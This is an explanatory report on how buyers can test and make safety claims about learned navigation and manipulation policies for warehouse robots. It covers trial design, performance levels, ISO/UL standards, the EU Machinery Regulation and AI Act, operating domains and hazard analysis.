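# Acceptance testing and coverage claims for learned robot navigation and manipulation policies

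## What is tested and what a safety claim says

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings and a goal into robot motion. In a warehouse, a navigation policy drives a mobile robot across the floor, and a manipulation policy moves an arm and gripper to pick up and place goods. Before putting such a robot to work, a buyer uses acceptance testing to check whether it does what the supplier promised and whether people can safely share the floor with it.

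Driverless warehouse vehicles have typically run on navigation programs that engineers write and tune by hand. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, describe these programs as dependable in the conditions they were built for, but expensive to re-tune for every new robot type and building. A learned policy shifts that work to data and training. It is much less certain that learned policies work reliably on industrial robots, and Abi Hana and colleagues, who work for the robot maker Idealworks and the chip maker NVIDIA, found little systematic testing of this. Industrial use is similarly uncertain for manipulation. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, used a language model to help rate 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

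The running example is an invented warehouse where 50 mobile robots work a combined 240,000 robot-hours a year. Ten times per robot-hour, a person comes close enough to a robot to affect its motion. Each such occasion is called an encounter, and the warehouse has 2.4 million of them a year. Even if the robots mishandle only one encounter in 100,000, that is 24 a year, or two a month.

### What a policy takes in and puts out

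Several times a second, a navigation policy takes in the latest sensor reading, the goal's position relative to the robot, and the robot's current speed. It then outputs a velocity command that sets how fast the robot drives and turns. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) uses this interface with a laser scan as the sensor reading. The policy that Abi Hana and colleagues tested on the iw.hub, an Idealworks transport robot, uses a single front camera, a short stretch of route and the robot's speed. It has no map and issues 5 to 8 commands a second. Some policies instead output waypoints, which a robot-specific controller then tracks, as *X-Nav* (2025) describes.

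A manipulation policy takes camera images, usually with the measured state of the arm, and outputs a small movement of the gripper or the joints. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes both forms of output. Vision-language-action models also take a written instruction, so an operator can ask for a particular box in plain words.

Engineers train most of these policies with imitation learning, reinforcement learning or a mixture. In imitation learning, they record an expert (a person or a program) as pairs of a situation s and the expert's action a*, then adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average difference between its action and a* over the recordings. For indoor driving, *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?* (2025) measured this difference as the mean squared error between the predicted and the expert's velocities.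 The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents behaviour cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning, as ordinary supervised learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without expert actions to copy. The policy acts, often in simulation, and a reward function scores each step. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives the same objective for robot arms.

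Abi Hana and colleagues combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning. They first trained a network to predict how the scene changes as the robot moves. They then trained a policy on top of it to imitate a path-following program, using 3.9 hours of driving in a digital twin (a simulated copy) of Idealworks' test hall. They froze that policy and used reinforcement learning to train a second network that corrects its commands.

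Neither matching recorded commands nor maximizing a reward is a safety requirement. An error that occurs in one frame out of a million barely changes the average error over the recordings, and a reward function includes only what somebody thought to score. A robot's actions also change what its sensors pick up next, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*. A small steering error can take the robot somewhere the expert never drove, where the recordings offer no guidance. A close match to recorded commands is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy drives. The tester needs trials, each a run of the policy from a set start to a judged outcome.

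### The layers of a warehouse robot

The learned policy is one part of the machine. Fleet software decides which robot fetches which load. DIN Media, a publisher of German technical rules, lists this guidance control system among the main components of a guided-vehicle installation, along with the vehicles. A route planner with a map may then plan the route, and the policy steers the robot along it and around obstacles. Conventional motion control turns the policy's velocity command into wheel speeds, within limits on acceleration. The protective stop works independently of the policy. A safety laser scanner measures the space around the robot and triggers a halt when something comes too close. This stop is a safety function, meaning that its failure immediately raises the risk of injury, and standards grade its resistance to dangerous failure with a performance level.

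| Layer | What it puts out | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment, often with a route planner | A goal and a route for each robot | A throughput run with many robots and real orders |
| Learned policy | A velocity command or a small arm movement | Repeated trials in set scenarios, with a separate count of protective stops |
| Motion control | Wheel or joint speeds | Braking and path tracking on scripted commands, without the policy |
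| Protective stop | A halt, whatever the policy commands | Test objects in the scanner's field while the robot drives at them |

A robot's success rate depends on other layers of the system as well as the learned policy, so it is easy to credit the wrong layer. When Abi Hana and colleagues placed a goal far away and out of sight, none of their three policies reached it in simulation. They then added a route planner to one of the policies on the real robot, and it arrived in every trial. That 100% success rate measures the planner and the policy together. Motion control also affects the success rate. In a simulated office, a policy trained and run with idealised motion, where the robot jumps straight to its commanded position, succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 58% for one trained and run with simulated wheels.

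The protective stop affects a safety claim more than any other layer. In a scenario with robots and dollies blocking the route, one of the learned policies had no collisions, but the scanner stopped the robot 1.70 times per trial. Reporting only "no collisions" would credit the policy with avoiding hazards that the scanner handled. The useful measure is the number of demands, which are the times the protective stop has to act because the policy did not avoid the hazard. If the policy in the invented warehouse failed to avoid the hazard in one encounter in a thousand, there would be 2,400 demands a year.

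### Three kinds of acceptance

IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) defines factory and site acceptance tests. A factory acceptance test demonstrates, typically at the supplier's premises, that the system meets its specification. A site acceptance test takes place where the system will run and checks the installation against the applicable standards, codes, specifications and installation instructions. The supplier usually carries out the factory test, perhaps with the buyer watching, and both rely on it when they agree to ship. The buyer relies on the site test because the buyer takes over operation of the robots afterward.

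Certification serves a different audience, since people who took no part in the sale, such as an insurer or a second buyer, can rely on it. ISO's *conformity assessment* page describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. The body's independence depends on its interest in the outcome. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) separates first-party work by the provider, second-party work by someone with a user's interest, and third-party work by someone with neither role. A consultant whom the supplier hires and controls still does first-party work. Abi Hana and colleagues also did first-party work, since their employers make the robot and the policy and they tested in Idealworks' own hall.

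The IEC document covers sites such as chemical plants and paper mills, and it expressly excludes the validation of safety systems. *Acceptance specification for automated guided vehicles (AGVS)* (2013), from the German engineers' association VDI, is closer to warehouse use. It gives the aim of acceptance as verifying that the supplier has kept the contract and observed the law. It lists several tests, including vehicle acceptance, coupling to other systems, a test run, availability and throughput, but none for a trained model.

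Where a test takes place matters especially for a learned policy. The policy that Abi Hana and colleagues trained only in NVIDIA's simulated environments got through the blocked route in 51.3% of simulated runs but 6.7% of real ones. A buyer with only the simulated figure could not have predicted that drop.

### Why conventional software testing transfers badly

Ordinary programs can't be tested exhaustively either, but a modest number of tests can be persuasive because testers can also read the program. They can trace a requirement such as "slow down near a crossing" to particular lines, review those lines and choose inputs that exercise them. A trained policy has no lines that correspond to a requirement. The policy that Abi Hana and colleagues deployed maps camera images directly to velocity commands without exposing the positions of the obstacles it reacts to, so testers have little to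 trace when a trial fails. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, allows static analysis as an alternative to testing, but notes that learned models' lack of explainability makes this hard.

Testers of ordinary software also save effort by grouping inputs. They try one value from a range and assume that its neighbours behave alike. Ordinary programs have abrupt jumps too, but the jump stands in the code, where a tester can find it and try both sides. With a learned policy nobody knows in advance where the groups end. Several benchmarks built on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, give a sense of the problem:

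- *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept every task fixed and changed only the rig: camera mounting, control rate, table height, gripper pads and so on. Pooled success of nine vision-language-action models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at middle severity and to 50.9% at the highest.
- *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found two models with 94% and 95% success under clean conditions. Under disturbance the slightly weaker one kept 58.33% and the other 49.67%.
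- *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found models most fragile to changes in camera viewpoint and in the robot's starting position, and comparatively tolerant of changes in light and background.

These results come from simulations, and the strongest disturbances are fairly large. The results are also averages, so they do not show where performance jumps suddenly between neighbouring inputs. They are still evidence against testing one nominal set-up and assuming the policy will work in others, since a camera can shift slightly in any warehouse.

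When a programmer changes one module, the structure of the program limits how far the effects can spread, so testers concentrate on that part. Retraining a model adjusts shared parameters, so it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Abi Hana and colleagues fine-tuned their model to recognise two more kinds of object, after resetting only the parts of the network specific to those two. Its accuracy on other objects, including pallets and forklifts, then dropped noticeably on NVIDIA's own test data. The loss was far greater in a simulation in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), where plain fine-tuning brought success on new tasks to 93% but reduced success on ten earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them at zero.

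Studies disagree about how general this forgetting is. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting with real-world demonstrations, again under plain sequential fine-tuning. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large pretrained models hold up well, and rehearsing old tasks during fine-tuning reduces the damage. The training recipe seems to matter a great deal. A buyer who receives an update often does not know the recipe, and so cannot tell from the supplier's description which behaviours have changed.

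The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States concludes that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face. That seems right, but the value of the tests one can run depends on what the tester wants to claim from them.

### Four kinds of claim

VDI blames vague wording in purchase orders for avoidable trouble and cost on both sides. "The robot is safe and reliable" is wording of that sort. For the invented warehouse, it could stand for any of these:

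- Success: the robots bring at least 98% of assigned loads to the right station without human help.
- Coverage: the tests included every combination of aisle width, lighting level and walking direction on the agreed list.
- Rarity: a robot strikes a person in fewer than one in ten million encounters.
- Guarantee: if the scanner detects an obstacle at least 2 metres ahead, the floor is dry and the load is within its limit, the robot always stops before contact.

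A success claim needs repeated trials of one fixed version of the policy. The starts and conditions must come from the operating domain, which is the stated site, floor, light, people, loads and speeds in which the robot is to work. The claim also needs a rule for what counts as success, and a confidence bound, because a finite number of trials can only estimate the success rate. Abi Hana and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot ends within 0.5 metres of the goal, almost at rest, and has not collided with anything. Their best policy shows 83.3% success on the blocked route but 0.24 collisions per trial. That is more collisions than failed trials, so the two figures cannot both follow the stated rule. The University of York guidance adds that test data must be separate from training data. Abi Hana and colleagues ran their real trials in the hall whose digital twin had supplied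 that policy's training data, so the trials support a claim about that hall and not about halls in general.

The evidence for a coverage claim is a written list of scenarios, a definition of when a scenario counts as exercised, and a log of the trials. The trial results are not part of this evidence.

Rarity claims need a lot of exposure. The invented warehouse would take more than four years to accumulate ten million encounters, so nobody can establish such a claim before acceptance by watching the robots at that site. A guarantee may need no trials of the property itself, because it rests on a proof that covers every case its assumptions allow. The main task is then to show that the real floor, load and scanner satisfy those assumptions.

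A high success rate does not imply that harm is rare. On the blocked route in Abi Hana and colleagues' tests, the most successful policy collided with obstacles (robots and dollies, not people), while a policy that reached the goal in only 54.8% of trials never did. Rare harm does not imply success either, since a robot that stays parked hits no one but also never reaches its goal.

Testing a policy in a condition does not mean it succeeds there. The policy trained only in NVIDIA's environments had about 30 real trials on the blocked route and failed nearly all of them. A high success rate may also come entirely from easy conditions. The same policy, for example, reached the goal in every trial on an empty floor.

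Proof that a robot stops for everything its scanner detects does not by itself support a rarity claim, such as that the robot will hardly ever hit anyone, because the proof rests on assumptions that can fail. The guarantee does not cover a person who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, or anyone on a wet floor. To get a rate, the tester has to estimate how often the assumptions fail and what happens when they do. A low rate does not establish a guarantee either, since a rate below one in ten million still allows the event. A safety case, the structured argument that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to support each step from one kind of claim to another with separate evidence.

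## The standards and laws that apply

Before planning trials, a tester has to find out which standards and laws apply to the machine and whether its learned policy performs a safety function. The standards set detailed requirements for scanners, brakes and stops. If the policy performs no safety function, those requirements don't cover most of its behaviour, and the buyer and supplier have to decide for themselves how to test it.

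The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase risk. In practice, the tester checks what the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on to protect people. If it relies on the scanner to stop the robot, the policy is not part of the safety function. But if it rates a blind corner as low risk because the policy has learned to slow down there, the policy performs a safety function, even if the supplier calls it a convenience feature.

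Standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or an insurer requires them. In the EU, if a machine follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

### Choosing the standard

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), usually cited as ISO 3691-4:2023, is the first standard to consult for a mobile robot that carries loads in a warehouse. It covers driverless industrial trucks and names autonomous mobile robots among its examples, so using a learned policy does not take a vehicle out of its scope. It also covers the control system around the trucks and the preparation of the floor. It does not cover the additional hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres or public zones, which are spaces open to people without training or instruction. If the invented warehouse had a collection counter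 where customers walked among the robots, the tester would need another standard for that area.

In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including mobile bases with an arm on top, which have the hazards of both a truck and an industrial robot. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, Part 2 is for the integrator who builds robots into a working system, and Part 3 is for the company that uses them. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade association behind the standard, announced Part 3 in October 2026.

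Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers the industrial robot arm as a product, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. Part 2 matters more for learned manipulation, because an arm that is safe when empty may not be safe when it swings a heavy box over a walkway.

UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including those that work among the public. Simbe (2026) announced in March that Tally, its shelf-scanning shop robot, was the first robot from a retail technology company to be certified to the standard. Tally passed more than 40 safety tests, including tests of people detection, protective stopping, stability and charging. The certifier, UL Solutions, checked the control functions with methods aligned with ISO 13849-1. The certification is independent evidence that Tally meets the standard,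 although the public account of it comes from Simbe. That account includes no failure rate per encounter or per robot-hour, so it does not support a claim that failures are rare.

Robots that must balance do not yet have their own finished standard. One in development, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project was approved in May 2025 and was aiming for publication around May 2028, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. These robots pose a problem for testers because the usual protective stop relies on a stationary machine being safe, but cutting the power could make a balancing robot topple onto the person it detected.

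### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function from a to e by its average frequency of dangerous failure. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect someone when needed. Level d means at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in every 1 to 10 million hours. Designers reach a level by combining reliable components, duplicated channels, self-checks that catch faults, and a controlled software development process.

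TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* describes a table of 27 safety functions with their minimum levels. Detecting people and controlling the brakes need level d, while the parking brake needs only level b. The guide covers the 2020 edition, but the 2023 edition's list of main changes includes no new levels, so level d very probably still applies to detecting people. A buyer should confirm this in the current table before putting it in a contract.

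The level depends on the truck's speed and the space around it. In one case that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, the truck may drive at its rated speed if it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead and level-d detection is active. With detection muted, the speed limit falls to 0.3 metres per second and the area becomes an operating hazard zone, which needs floor markings or extra warnings. A good scanner is therefore not enough to support a supplier's promise of full speed in narrow aisles.

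Each year in the hypothetical warehouse, 240,000 robot-hours at performance level d would mean 0.024 to 0.24 dangerous failures of the personnel-detection function across the fleet, or one every 4 to 42 years. A failure can hurt someone only once a person needs the robot to stop, and how soon that happens depends on the policy.

Suppose the policy causes 2,400 demands a year, as in the earlier example, or one per 100 robot-hours. If a fault in the stop remains hidden for 10 robot-hours, the chance of a demand during that time is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. With a policy that causes ten times as many demands, it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. At the highest failure rate that level d allows, the stop would fail when needed about once in 44 years with the better policy and about once in 7 years with the worse one, even though both fleets have the same scanner with the same performance level. The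 calculation assumes that demands arrive independently and at a steady rate, which may not be true in real warehouses.

A performance level mainly measures how well a function withstands faults in its parts. It does not work as a grade for a learned policy, because a trained network can misread a scene while every part works perfectly. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick from the records of many similar relays, but they have no comparable record for a new policy's errors, such as mistaking a crouching worker for a box.

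### Keeping the policy outside the safety function

Most designers avoid this difficulty by keeping the policy out of the safety function. A separate safety controller triggers the protective stop, using its own speed measurement and the scanner's protective field, which is the area that must stay clear. The manufacturer can then apply the established methods to a fairly small, conventional part of the machine and change the policy without redesigning the stop.

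This only works if the policy is separate from the safety controller. The policy must not be able to mute the scanner, shrink the protective field or alter the speed measurement that sets the field's size. The policy and the safety controller also should not share a computer or power supply whose failure could disable the stop. A tester can ask for the wiring and software diagrams and trace each path from the policy to the safety controller, then run trials that command the worst possible speeds and turns to check whether the diagrams are right.

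I think the bigger problem is what the stop does not cover.

ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person in its path. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. It also sets no performance level for steering, which is one of the main things a navigation policy controls. In many of the 2.4 million yearly encounters in the invented warehouse, the person would be moving, and the outcome would depend heavily on how early the policy slows down or gives way.

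Manipulation has a similar gap. A scanner can stop an arm when someone comes close, but it cannot detect that the policy has gripped a carton by a loose flap or left it overhanging a shelf. The carton may fall an hour later, when the arm is elsewhere. Unless another safeguard covers that hazard, such as a barrier below the shelf, the risk assessment still relies on the policy to handle cartons safely.

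A robot can therefore meet the truck standard with a poor policy. Frequent scanner stops, like those in Abi Hana and colleagues' tests, would not make it fail a scanner test. The standard's tests for detecting people check whether the stop works, but not how often the policy triggers it, whether the robot reaches its goal, or how it behaves after retraining.

### Guidance on AI in functional safety

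ISO and IEC addressed part of this gap in a 2024 technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469). It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second is the common design in warehouses.

The report also distinguishes AI that can affect a safety function indirectly from AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. A navigation policy seems to belong in the first group, even when it can't interfere with the stop, because it changes how often the stop is needed.

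The report sorts AI used inside safety functions into three classes: models simple enough for the established functional-safety standards, models that need additional methods, and models for which no adequate set of methods is known. A large network that maps camera images to motion is hard to place in the first class. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot properly claim certified compliance with it. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A contract that cites the successor should name the part and edition, since a draft can change.

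### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. The published text originally gave the date as 14 January, which the European Parliament's summary repeats, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected it. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from the German accident insurers' association, there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two laws, so the Directive applies through 19 January.

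The law that applies to each robot depends on when the supplier first places it on the EU market. If the hypothetical warehouse received 30 robots in December 2026 and another 20 in February 2027, the two deliveries could fall under different laws even if the robots were identical. The buyer should ask for the declaration of conformity for each delivery.

The buyer can also be responsible, because the European Union counts a company as a manufacturer if it makes a machine and puts it into service for its own use. A robot delivered without its policy can still count as machinery if the only thing missing is the upload of software for its intended application. A later software change may bring new duties if it creates a hazard that the manufacturer did not plan for and that requires new protective measures.

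For most machinery, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself. Annex I, Part A of the Regulation lists six categories that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machinery with such systems built in. The notified body can examine the design, assess the manufacturer's full quality system or verify an individual unit.

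In *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery concludes that the mandatory assessment in the category for built-in systems covers only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. A certificate for a learned person detector would therefore give a warehouse no information about the navigation policy on the same robot.

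### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

The EU Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover any trained model, because its behaviour evolved during training, or only models that keep learning in service. Most deployed models stop learning before they are sold, so only the broader reading would cover them.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading, under which the rule covers even a frozen reinforcement-learning model. It reasons that the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, and that freezing the parameters does not make the behaviour more predictable. Intertek sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in a wide rule, but its argument from the rule's purpose has some force. Few manufacturers would let a person detector update itself on a working robot,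 so the narrow reading would leave almost no products in the category.

The wording suggests that not every trained model is self-evolving. If every one were, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the phrase "machine learning approaches". Annex III, which contains the essential safety requirements, also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", as quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on CE marking. The passage covers hazards that arise during the machine's lifecycle but are foreseeable when it goes on the market, which fits a machine that changes after sale better than one with fixed parameters.

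| Design | If any trained model counts | If only learning in service counts |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional scanner triggers the stop and a learned policy only drives | No third-party assessment on this ground | No third-party assessment on this ground |
| A frozen network detects people and triggers the stop | Third-party assessment | No third-party assessment on this ground |
| A network that keeps learning detects people and triggers the stop | Third-party assessment | Third-party assessment |

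The dispute therefore does not affect the common design, as long as the policy really performs no safety function, but it matters a lot for a supplier that wants to replace the safety scanner with cameras and a frozen network. The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but if a supplier relies on it and authorities or a court later disagree, its robots could lack a valid assessment. The Commission's guide may help, although IBF Solutions describes the chapters released so far as drafts that may still change. Until the question is settled, a cautious buyer would ask for third-party assessment of any learned safety function.

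### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act originally applied its high-risk requirements directly to certain AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. AI in machinery can still be classified as high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Machinery Regulation is to impose them instead.

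The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act.

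Not every navigation policy will face these requirements. AI built into a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. Under the amended definition, functions intended solely for automation or convenience are not safety functions, but a component whose failure endangers people is still a safety component. This could include a policy that drives a heavy robot. Whether such a policy is high-risk would then depend on whether the product needs third-party assessment, so the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" also affects who must meet the 2028 requirements.

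The European Union says in the preamble that without the move, manufacturers would have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine, and it promises a consistent level of protection. Trade unions objected that the change weakens protection for workers. They could cite the same preamble, which also describes the AI Act as complementing product laws without duplicating them, and mentions existing ways of combining the paperwork.

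The list of what the Commission must carry over also gives the unions' concern some support. It includes the requirements for AI systems and several duties of their providers, but not Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. One of these duties requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. National employment law may fill the gap, but the new machinery requirements do not have to. How much protection is lost will depend on the Commission's text. The notified bodies' guidance will also need revision, because one of the sheets from May 2026 relies on the AI Act's former arrangement for machinery.

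### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's mandatory third-party assessment for learned safety functions. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can use industry standards as evidence of what a careful employer should have known. OSHA also recognises laboratories that certify products. UL 3300 is on its list of appropriate test standards, as Simbe notes, but that listing does not by itself require a warehouse to buy a robot certified to UL 3300. If the invented warehouse were in the US, its buyer would usually make R15.08 binding through the purchase contract.

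In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 implement the older EU Directive and have no category for self-evolving behaviour. Employers have a separate duty to provide suitable work equipment and keep it safe. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law, so the new Regulation applies there from 20 January 2027. A robot with a learned person detector could therefore need third-party assessment for a warehouse in Belfast but not for one in Birmingham.

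## Setting the acceptance criteria

A requirement such as "The robot shall move safely around people" can't be tested, because no result would clearly contradict it. To write a testable criterion, the buyer and supplier have to agree on where the robot must work, what could go wrong there, what counts as a failure, how often they will tolerate failures, and how confident they need to be that the robot stays within that limit. They should agree on this before the first trial, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose definitions that suit the results.

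For the invented warehouse, one such criterion could be: "In the agreed aisles, with the agreed mix of encounters, one fixed version of the policy causes fewer than 0.02 demands per robot-hour, with 95% confidence."

### The operating domain

An operating domain is easiest to test against when it is written as checkable statements. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes domains this way, using statements about listed attributes. For lighting, a checkable statement would be "200 to 1,000 lux at floor level" rather than "normal lighting."

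Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes an operating domain for a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics, with a structured indoor layout, speeds up to 2.0 metres per second, light from 1,000 to 10,000 lux, people continuously present and at most 40 robots per zone. The framework is a proposal still in development. Many storage aisles are much dimmer than 1,000 lux, so if a buyer copied the lighting range, the supplier's promises might not cover the buyer's own aisles. The fleet limit also needs checking, because 40 robots is twice the number that the system in one of Negri's accident scenarios was designed for. In that scenario, 50 robots share the system, and its response delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds although nothing has broken.

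The description should also state how common each condition is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy on average, while the opposite mix would give 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

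Suppose the policy in the invented warehouse causes 1 demand per 1,000 encounters in open aisles and 11 per 1,000 at blind corners. If 10% of encounters happen at corners, the overall rate is 2 per 1,000, or 0.02 per robot-hour. A test course with 30% of encounters at corners would double that rate. Unless the buyer and supplier agree on the mix of encounters, they could both test honestly and still disagree about whether the robot passed.

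A robot can also leave its domain, for example when a lighting circuit fails. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety has to include staying inside the domain, and that the autonomous system is responsible for this unless someone else is. The criteria therefore need to state how the robot must respond at each limit. Negri proposes that the robot slow to 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds when its inputs look unfamiliar or a sensor degrades. Testers can check this by deliberately creating those conditions.

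### Hazards with no broken part

In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) assessed mobile robots on construction sites. They recorded details of the robot and site, listed the hazards, and rated each by severity, exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding harm. They recommend repeating the assessment after each fix, because a fix can create a new hazard.

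A learned policy can cause harm even when every part works, though many hazard lists start with parts that break, such as a worn brake. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. The system may perceive its surroundings wrongly, cope badly with varied inputs or make an unexpected decision. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun shining into a camera, that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour.

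System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to search for these hazards. The analyst lists the possible harms, draws a diagram of which controller commands what, and examines each command. University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or holds it too long. In the invented warehouse, the analysis could find these hazards:

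- The policy doesn't slow down for a picker because it misjudges a person in a yellow vest. Negri includes a similar scenario, in which the vests do not match the training data.
- The arm releases a carton too early and leaves it hanging over the edge of a shelf.
- A robot stops for an obstacle and stays there, blocking a fire exit.

Engineers can easily miss the last hazard because they usually think of stopping as safe. Negri's table links a stop held too long only to downtime, but in an evacuation it could lead to deaths. Using the fleet software to route robots away from exits may fix this. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* likewise found that route selection and operating rules could improve safety significantly, beyond the design of the robots.

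No hazard list will be complete. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, point out that engineers know what harm looks like but can't foresee every way it could happen. They imagine a delivery robot that leaves an icy road for what it takes to be grass, and slides across snow towards a group of children. Tests based on written requirements would miss this if nobody had thought to mention snow. The injury criterion should therefore count every contact that causes injury, whatever led to it.

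The approach in ISO 21448 suits learned robots well. The standard mentions machine learning and calls for acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It also calls for known and unknown scenarios to be evaluated separately. However, it covers only series-production road vehicles, so a robot supplier can borrow the method but can't claim that a warehouse robot falls under the standard. *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025) has already adapted the method for mining vehicles.

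Two gaps in the standard also matter for robots. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", so the buyer and supplier have to write their own failure definitions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds the standard vague about how to turn a whole-vehicle risk target into performance targets for components.

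### Definitions that two observers would score alike

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that evaluators answer a set of yes/no questions during each test, including one about unexpected collisions. These questions work best with measurable thresholds, because anyone with the measurements would reach the same answer. For instance, *PACT* (2026) counts an object as toppled if it tilts more than 60 degrees while the gripper isn't touching it.

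The thresholds below are invented for the warehouse, except for the near-miss limit, which comes from Negri's speed rule.

| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| Collision | The robot or its load touches a person, vehicle, rack or object that the task does not require it to touch. Contacts less than 2 seconds apart count as one. |
| Injuring contact | The robot, its load, or something it pushes or drops hits a person, and the first-aid log records treatment. |
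| Near miss | The robot moves faster than 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre of a person, without contact. |
| Intervention | A person touches the robot, presses a stop button or sends a command in order to rescue, correct or stop it. |
| Deadlock | A robot with a task and no instruction to wait moves less than 0.5 metres in 60 seconds. Robots that block one another count as one deadlock. |
| Task failure | The right load does not reach the right place on time, undamaged, with at most 2 centimetres of overhang and without an intervention. |

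One event can belong in several rows. A robot that hits a rack, jams and needs a worker to free it has had a collision, an intervention and a task failure. The hazard analysis may add events, such as a robot standing in a marked exit zone for more than 10 seconds. An injury without contact, such as a fall while dodging a robot, needs its own row.

Testers can't injure people to measure an injury rate, so the trials need a substitute for injury, such as exceeding a force limit on an instrumented dummy. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) used a person's presence in the danger zone during ultraviolet treatment as the substitute.

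The overhang limit is meant to catch loads that could fall after the task ends. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept its simulation running for five seconds after each completed task to see whether objects moved or fell. That would catch an orange rolling off a plate but not a carton that slips an hour later, so measuring the carton's position is more useful here. To check the definitions, two people can score the same recordings separately and rewrite any definition that leads them to different scores.

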